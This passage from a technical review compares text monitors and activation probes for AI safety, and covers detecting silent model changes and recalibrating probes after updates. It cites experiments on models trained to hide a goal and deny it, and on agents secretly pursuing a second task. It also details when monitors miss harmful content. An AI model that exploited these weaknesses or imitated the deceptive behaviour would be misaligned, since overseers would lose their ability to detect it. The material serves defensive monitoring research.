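The training helped probes as well. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning had not become less readable, monitors predicted from part of the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. On three sets of harmful requests, the training raised a text monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) by 5 to 11 points and a linear probe's by 3 to 9 points. This seems to be partly because the trained model was less likely to plan to comply in its reasoning and then give a safe answer.

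The same text monitor may therefore work better or worse after a developer replaces the model, depending on how the new model was trained. Switching to a probe doesn't remove this dependence.

### What the text leaves out

A text monitor can't measure how close a model came to giving a different answer. "The ship sank in 1912" looks the same whether the model gave "1912" a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. Semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers to the same question, recovers some of this information, but it performed worse than LOS-Net.

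The clearest case of missing information is when two models make the same statement and only one is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two versions might deny the same goal when only one of them has it. A text monitor could tell these denials apart only by accidental differences in wording, while a probe separated one such pair with an AUROC of 99.5%.

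Across eight versions with different goals, the probes' AUROC ranged from 63% to 99.7%, with a median of 90.8%. A much simpler gray-box score did just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This score had a median AUROC of 91.3%, so recovering the missing information didn't require activations.

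A text monitor sometimes fails only because it lacks the relevant facts. The same probes detected false answers to politically sensitive questions with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. But another language model had produced the labels from the text of the answers, so a text monitor with the right facts could detect the false answers too.

### Text monitors against probes

In the largest recent comparison, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. They used over a million labeled passages from agent sessions, and set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading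 the text, caught 72.7%.

The probe's lead can't come from information missing from the text, because language models produced the labels by reading the text, in a slower process with several calls per passage. The probe was trained on those labels, whereas Kimi K3 worked from instructions alone. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

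On single requests, which were unlike the probe's training data, its lead mostly disappeared. With the same thresholds, the probe caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Over the range of false-positive rates below 10%, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did better than the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents instructed to secretly pursue a second task. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% and the best text monitor 97.7%. The AUROCs were close, but at a 1% false-positive rate one of the probes flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor Kimi K3 did. The text monitors didn't see the agent's reasoning and had no task-specific training, while the probes were trained on about 153,000 labeled transcripts.

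In Kramár and colleagues' Gemini experiments, the better monitor depended on the kind of prompt. Their selected probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attack requests. The probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, while Flash flagged 14.1%. But the probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. Each monitor was measured at a single threshold, so these miss rates aren't compared at equal false-positive rates.

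Probes need enough labeled data to perform comparably to text monitors. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends plain probes when computation is limited for both training and use, and reports strong gains from larger data sets. The gap between probes and text monitors seems to shrink when the text monitor is also trained for the task. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, probes were about as robust as small text classifiers trained for the task.

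### Do activations reveal harm that the model itself misses?

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares text classifiers and activation monitors trained on the same examples. It also includes the model's own refusals as a baseline, which most studies leave out. This baseline matters because a monitor that flags only what the model would refuse anyway adds little protection.

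They tested 38 versions of activation monitors on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts, reworded to sound more innocent or wrapped in a justification. It also had 536 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared the shares of harmful prompts caught. The table gives medians over the 15 models, at a median false-positive rate of 4.5%.

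| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | Activation at the end of the request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe | Activation at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe | Activation at the end of the request | 36.0% |
| Latent Guard | Activation just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 23.9% |
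| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 39.5% |

Latent Guard, an earlier monitor, compares an activation with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. It did much better just before the reply, but Mishra and colleagues suspected that it was reading the model's decision to refuse and not the harm in the request. To check, they took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's monitor predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the same for B. Then

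Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

A text monitor gives each prompt the same score for both models, even though the correct predictions for the two models are opposite. So if π_AB is 0.7, π_BA must be 0.3, and Π is zero. A positive Π means the score follows the individual model's behavior. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply.

The same pattern held across all 38 versions. Every version with Π of at least 0.25 caught more than the refusals did, and none with Π of 0.18 or less clearly did. Part of this gain was an artifact, because the study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a standard phrase. A check of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words.

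The one exception was when the threshold was set using only the harmless prompts with alarming words. Linear and neural-network probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught about 50 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did, while a text classifier trained on the same examples caught 3 points more. At that threshold, however, the linear probe applied at the end of the request flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 4% for the refusals.

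These results are discouraging for activation monitors that have to keep working when the model changes. Monitors built on activations that were mostly independent of the model's decision did about as well as a text classifier, which needs no porting. The better monitors used activations that tracked the model's decision, which differs from model to model. But the study covered only simple monitors at two positions, with at most 2,000 training examples per class, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for larger probes that read the whole text.

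### Combining the two, and what each query costs

A text monitor and a probe make partly different mistakes, which is the main argument for using both. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combining their scores gave stronger protection than either alone. A cascade also saves money. If the probe costs *p* per query, the text monitor costs *t*, and the probe passes on a share *d* of the traffic, the average cost is

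*p* + *d* × *t*

When *d* is 8% and the probe costs almost nothing, this is about 8% of the cost of running the text monitor on everything. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of one cascade that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's. Anthropic's cascade, whose second stage combines a probe with a text classifier, used a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which one text classifier read every exchange.

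How much computation a text monitor needs depends heavily on how it reaches a verdict. An ordinary guard model needs one pass through its network, and the guard in *Safety Reconstructed* needs six, three for each possible label. A guard that writes out its reasoning needs another pass for every token it writes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) avoids those extra passes by training a classifier to give the verdict in one step.

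Probes slow the model somewhat too. With 64 users at once, Alfano and colleagues' probe lowered Beam's text generation rate by 4.8% when it shared a graphics processor with the model, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the slowdown to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

A cascade that uses a probe to decide which traffic reaches a text monitor is only as portable as the probe. Suppose the probe stops working after a model change and passes on a random 8% of the traffic. The text monitor still works, but it can now catch at most about 8% of the harmful cases. Until someone has refitted and tested the probe, it is safer to run the text monitor on all traffic, even though this takes more compute.

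## Checking and repairing a monitor after a model change

Someone has to notice that a model has changed before they can retest its monitor. A company that runs its own model knows when it installs a new one, but a company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider replaces it. In January 2026, for example, the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B, a different model twice the size. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, but other changes go unannounced, and some are accidental. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

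Unannounced model changes are mainly a risk for monitors that read text or output probabilities. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so its operator would normally be told about an update.

### Detecting silent changes from outputs

Even an unchanged model can give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, because servers process many users' requests together and the mix affects rounding. Tests for model changes therefore compare a sample of outputs from before a possible change with a sample from after it.

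The cheapest test uses log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" several times, requested one token of output, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Their statistic is

*S* = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

If one token's mean goes from −1.2 to −1.5 and another's from −2.0 to −2.1, *S* is 0.2. The outputs were reshuffled between the two samples many times to find out whether this *S* is unusually large. If few of the reshuffles give an *S* that large, the model has probably changed.

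This test distinguished 290 altered versions of five small open models from the originals with an AUROC of 91.5%. Asking 100 algebra questions instead gave 87.8% and would cost over 2,000 times as much. Hourly checks of 189 live endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. No provider the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change. The test's main limit is that it needs log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

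B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection*, needs only the model's text output. It searches for border inputs, short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature 0 a model should always pick the top token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences can change which one it picks. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie. For each of five border inputs, B3IT compares how often each token appears in 50 stored outputs and three new ones. If the stored outputs for each input are half "A" and half "B", an unchanged model would give three identical outputs on any one input a quarter of the time, but on all five only about once in a thousand checks.

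B3IT reached an AUROC of 90%, compared with 61% for the next-best text-only method at the same cost. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes, including one at Together AI. The method fails if a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too.

Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) present in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compares short answers instead of single tokens. It converts each answer to a vector and calculates an energy distance for each prompt:

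2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

This distance is zero, apart from sampling noise, if the old and new answers come from the same distribution. Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all prompts and reshuffles the answers to see how unusual the total is. Repeating such a test every few hours would eventually produce a false alarm, so Stability Monitor combines the results with a method designed for repeated testing. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. A change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

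If a model's weights are public, an operator can also compare the hosted model with a local copy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, collected one answer from the provider and 100 from the local copy for each of 100 prompts. They scored every answer by how highly the local copy ranked its tokens. For each prompt, *r* is the share of local answers that score below the provider's answer, with ties broken at random. If the models are the same, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the *n* values sorted from lowest to highest, the statistic

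ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

measures how far they are from evenly spread. Zhu and colleagues let an altered model answer anywhere from none to all of the requests and averaged the chance of detection over that range. It was 86% to 90% for hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, 39% to 64% for 4-bit quantization, and 5% to 13% for 8-bit quantization, where 5% is what chance alone would give.

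The dollar figures below assume GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | Access | Requests per check | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Output probabilities | 1 single token, with at least 10 checks pooled on each side of a comparison | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | 15 single tokens | $2.20 |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 short answers | No published figure |
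| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens | No published figure |

An alarm from any of these tests is a reason to retest the monitor, but it doesn't mean the monitor has failed. When Stability Monitor flagged a model at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine broke down. That switch might not have affected a safety monitor.

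### Fine-tuning breaks more probes than quantization does

Some kinds of model update affect monitors more than others. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. One monitor detected harmful requests, another high-stakes situations, a third personal information, and a fourth (the "refusal" monitor) unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar.

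Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Duan trained one set each for general instructions, safety and privacy, and tested each set both kept separate from the model's own weights and merged into them. For the seventh, Duan trained another safety set on top of a quantized model (QLoRA). With six layers and five versions of each probe, this came to 2,520 cases, not counting three kinds of quantization that were unavailable for Gemma.

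| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 5 points | Ended below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, general 8-bit and 4-bit | −0.2 points | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | −0.6 points | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | −0.6 points | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −3.7 points | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −3.8 points | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 points | 53.8% | 13.8% |

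Zhu and colleagues could barely detect 8-bit quantization, and it is also unlikely to hurt a probe much. Merging the added weights made almost no difference, which suggests the damage comes from the fine-tuning itself and not from how the software applies those weights.

Privacy probes were the most fragile, with 57% losing at least 5 points, compared with 36% of probes for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions were trained to remove personal information, which may have changed what the privacy probes read. But safety fine-tuning left the refusal probes mostly intact, so retraining a behavior doesn't always break the probe for it.

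Duan trained new probes on the fine-tuned models in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC lost after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models evidently still represented the difference between the two classes, but in a direction that the old probes' weights no longer matched.

Duan also tried to predict the losses before testing the updated model, using the kind of update and properties of the probe and the old activations. For a kind of update missing from the training data, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average over similar cases. For a model missing from the training data, the advantage was much smaller, at 0.67 compared with 0.64. Such predictions could help a developer decide which monitors to retest first.

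### Moving the activations back without labels

If the signal has only moved, a map may be able to bring it back. Duan ran unlabeled prompts through the old and updated models and fitted a matrix *A* that converts a new activation *h*′ into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then computes

score = *w* · *Ah*′ + *b*

In a separate set of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111. The standard for a repair was lenient: recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing it above 70%. But recovery was often nearly complete. Privacy probes fell 13 to 15 points from 85.5% after the update, and the map brought them back to between 85.3% and 86.1%. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

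Two models are too few to show how general this is, and every updated model kept its predecessor's tokenizer, width and number of layers. Mapping between a model and its own fine-tuned version is much easier than fitting maps or adapters between model families. Anchored probes are another option for such updates. Bakker and Louizos found that they lost less than 5 points on average after light refusal fine-tuning.

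A developer with probes for several older models can also combine them. Alpman and Altun rotated probes from several other model families into a new model's coordinates and averaged them. On the three tasks where rotated probes performed noticeably worse than probes trained on the new model, averaging closed 38% to 46% of the gap.

### An unchanged AUROC with ten times the false alarms

Duan's repair standard concerns AUROC, which stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose harmless and harmful prompts both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 and 3 respectively. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. Then an update raises or lowers every score by 1.04.

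| Change to every score | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 1% | 75% |
| +1.04 | 98.3% | 10% | 96% |
| −1.04 | 98.3% | 0.04% | 36% |

On a million harmless prompts a day, the upward shift raises false alarms from 10,000 to 100,000. The downward shift is more dangerous because users complain less while the monitor misses almost two-thirds of the harmful prompts.

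Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that real model updates can make a probe flag more harmless prompts or miss more harmful ones. They set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied them to the next version of the model with the same threshold. Going from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned one raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by 0.6 points. Going from version 0.1 of the instruction-tuned model to version 0.2 cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell by 0.4 points.

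In 18 such tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 points. By Duan's criteria, none of these probes needed attention. Eight of the ten increases were in a group of nine tests, most of which involved updates that turned a base model into an assistant. But that group also used a different prompt format from the rest, so the kind of update may not explain the increases.

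A constant shift in the scores describes many of these changes fairly well. In 73% of a further 63 tests, it accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Allowing the spread of the scores to change as well raised this share to about 90%.

### Resetting the threshold

An operator can find out whether the threshold has failed by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many the monitor flags. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC detected 2%. The count correctly raised no alarm in 89% of the remaining cases.

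The same prompts can supply the new threshold, which is the score that only 1% of them reach. In nine of Shire and Kim's tests, the false-positive rate after this reset averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. Resetting the threshold can't restore lost accuracy, though: after the Mistral update with the 15% false-positive rate, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. If the monitor reads answers, the new model has to answer the stored prompts first, and somebody should check that the answers are harmless.

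This method assumes that the stored prompts resemble the harmless prompts the monitor will be used on. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in one data set, but the probes they had moved to the target model then flagged 31% of those in another, many of which sounded alarming. Probes trained on the target model flagged 27%, so most of the problem came from the choice of prompts rather than the transfer. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar effect with real users. With its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on curated instructions, a detector called MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from actual chats.

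A small stored set of harmless prompts also makes the threshold imprecise. With 1,000 prompts, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.6%. Ten harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless could push the threshold above the scores of all the harmless ones.

An operator without harmless prompts can use unlabeled traffic and keep flagging the same share of it, which assumes that the share of harmful prompts hasn't changed. Suppose 1% of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and the monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones and 75% of the harmful ones. It flags 990 + 750 = 1,740 prompts. If 5% of prompts are harmful after the model change, the monitor still flags only 1,740. There are now 5,000 harmful prompts, so it catches at most 35% of them. In Shire and Kim's tests of this situation, the monitor caught 21% to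 32% of harmful prompts.

If the harmful share falls to zero, all 1,740 flags are false alarms. Monitors of answers are especially prone to this error because a safer model writes fewer harmful answers. Higher scores might come from more harmful traffic or from a shift in the model's activations, and an operator can't tell which from the scores alone. When the label describes the prompt, running the same prompts through both models removes the ambiguity. If only new traffic is available, an operator could discard what a text monitor flags and set the threshold on the rest. Harmful prompts that the text monitor misses would then push the threshold up, and harmless prompts that it wrongly flags would push it down.

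Shire and Kim also tried recalculating the averages and spreads that a probe uses to scale its inputs. When they used an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, as in the probe's training data, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When 99% of the prompts were harmless, the rate was 5 to 24 times the target, because centering the scale on harmless prompts raised all of those prompts' scores.

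The monitor's threshold still needs to be reset after using a map like Duan's. When Shire and Kim kept the old threshold, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with maps fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 of the 27 with rotations.

### A test procedure

Developers can find some faults in a portable monitor with a single model and no labels. They make one copy of the model with its token numbers shuffled and another with attention heads swapped within a layer, rearranging the matching weights and tokenizer entries so that the model's behavior stays the same. They confirm that each copy gives the same answers as the original, then compare the monitor's scores. If the monitor is designed to ignore the change, any difference beyond rounding error comes from a bug, such as code that breaks ties by token number.

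Something similar seems to have happened by accident on a live endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens in their log-probability data change while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Sorted probabilities would not have changed, but a list of matched tokens like LADE's might have needed rebuilding.

The next test splits the same text differently, for example by replacing the token "vinegar" with "vin" and "egar". The scores needn't match exactly, because the model responds differently to unusual splits. But if they vary by nearly as much as the typical gap between harmful and harmless text, the monitor depends too heavily on how the text is split. The test should also add or remove a leading space. Zhu and colleagues ran a rival test that flagged one provider's model as different every time, apparently because the provider dropped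 the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

Neither test shows whether a monitor works on a model that has learned different things. To test that, developers should hold out whole model families, so that success on Llama-2-13B doesn't count as evidence for a monitor trained on Llama-2-7B. Bakker and Louizos's mathematics probes did well within their original group of models but barely beat guessing on GPT-OSS-20B, and no test within the group would have revealed this. But when Alpman and Altun added Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 to their Qwen and Gemma models, the best moved probes kept 87% to 99% of their margin over guessing on the new pairs. Developers should report the results for each target model separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

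For every target, developers should report the false-positive rate and the share of problems caught at the threshold they would use in practice. Monitors with similar AUROCs can differ widely on these measures. At a 5% false-positive rate, Alpman and Altun's difference-of-means probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts after transfer and their logistic probes caught 51%, although their AUROCs were only six or seven points apart. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor of AI agents had an AUROC of 95.7% but caught only 64% of cases at a threshold designed to keep false alarms below 5%. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.2 points takes about 10,000 harmless cases.

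A check should also report a separate figure for each kind of problem. On Llama-3-8B, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK had an AUROC of 91.8% for one type of attack but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a 5% false-positive threshold. This can happen when the attacks score higher than about 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%. On Llama-2-7B, letting the false-positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the same type of attack from 11% to 100%.

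If a label depends only on the text, as in BookMIA, a monitor can transfer perfectly without learning anything about the model. Developers can check how much of the result this could explain by training a text-only classifier on the same examples. On one set of prompt injections, Alpman and Altun's text classifiers scored 99.6% and their transferred probes scored 99.0%, which is no evidence that activations help. On a set of harmful requests, the text classifiers scored 76% and the transferred probes 95%, which is much better evidence. When the label describes the model's behavior, developers can test only on prompts to which the source and target models responded differently, as Mishra and colleagues did.

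The last test is to train a new monitor of the same design on labeled examples from the target model. Comparing it with the transferred monitor helps show whether the signal has moved or is missing from the target model.

| Moved monitor | Monitor trained on the target | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks cases well, wrong false-positive rate | Ranks cases well | Scores have shifted | Reset the threshold |
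| Ranks cases poorly | Ranks cases well | Signal has moved, or the behavior has changed | Fit a map, or retrain |
| Ranks cases poorly | Ranks cases poorly | Signal is missing, or the monitor reads the wrong place | Try other layers or positions, or a text monitor |

This test requires labels, but perhaps not many, since fewer than 60 were enough to match a moved probe on Alpman and Altun's four tasks. A poor result from the new monitor is harder to interpret than a good one, because the monitor may have had too few examples or the model may represent the problem in a way a linear probe can't detect.
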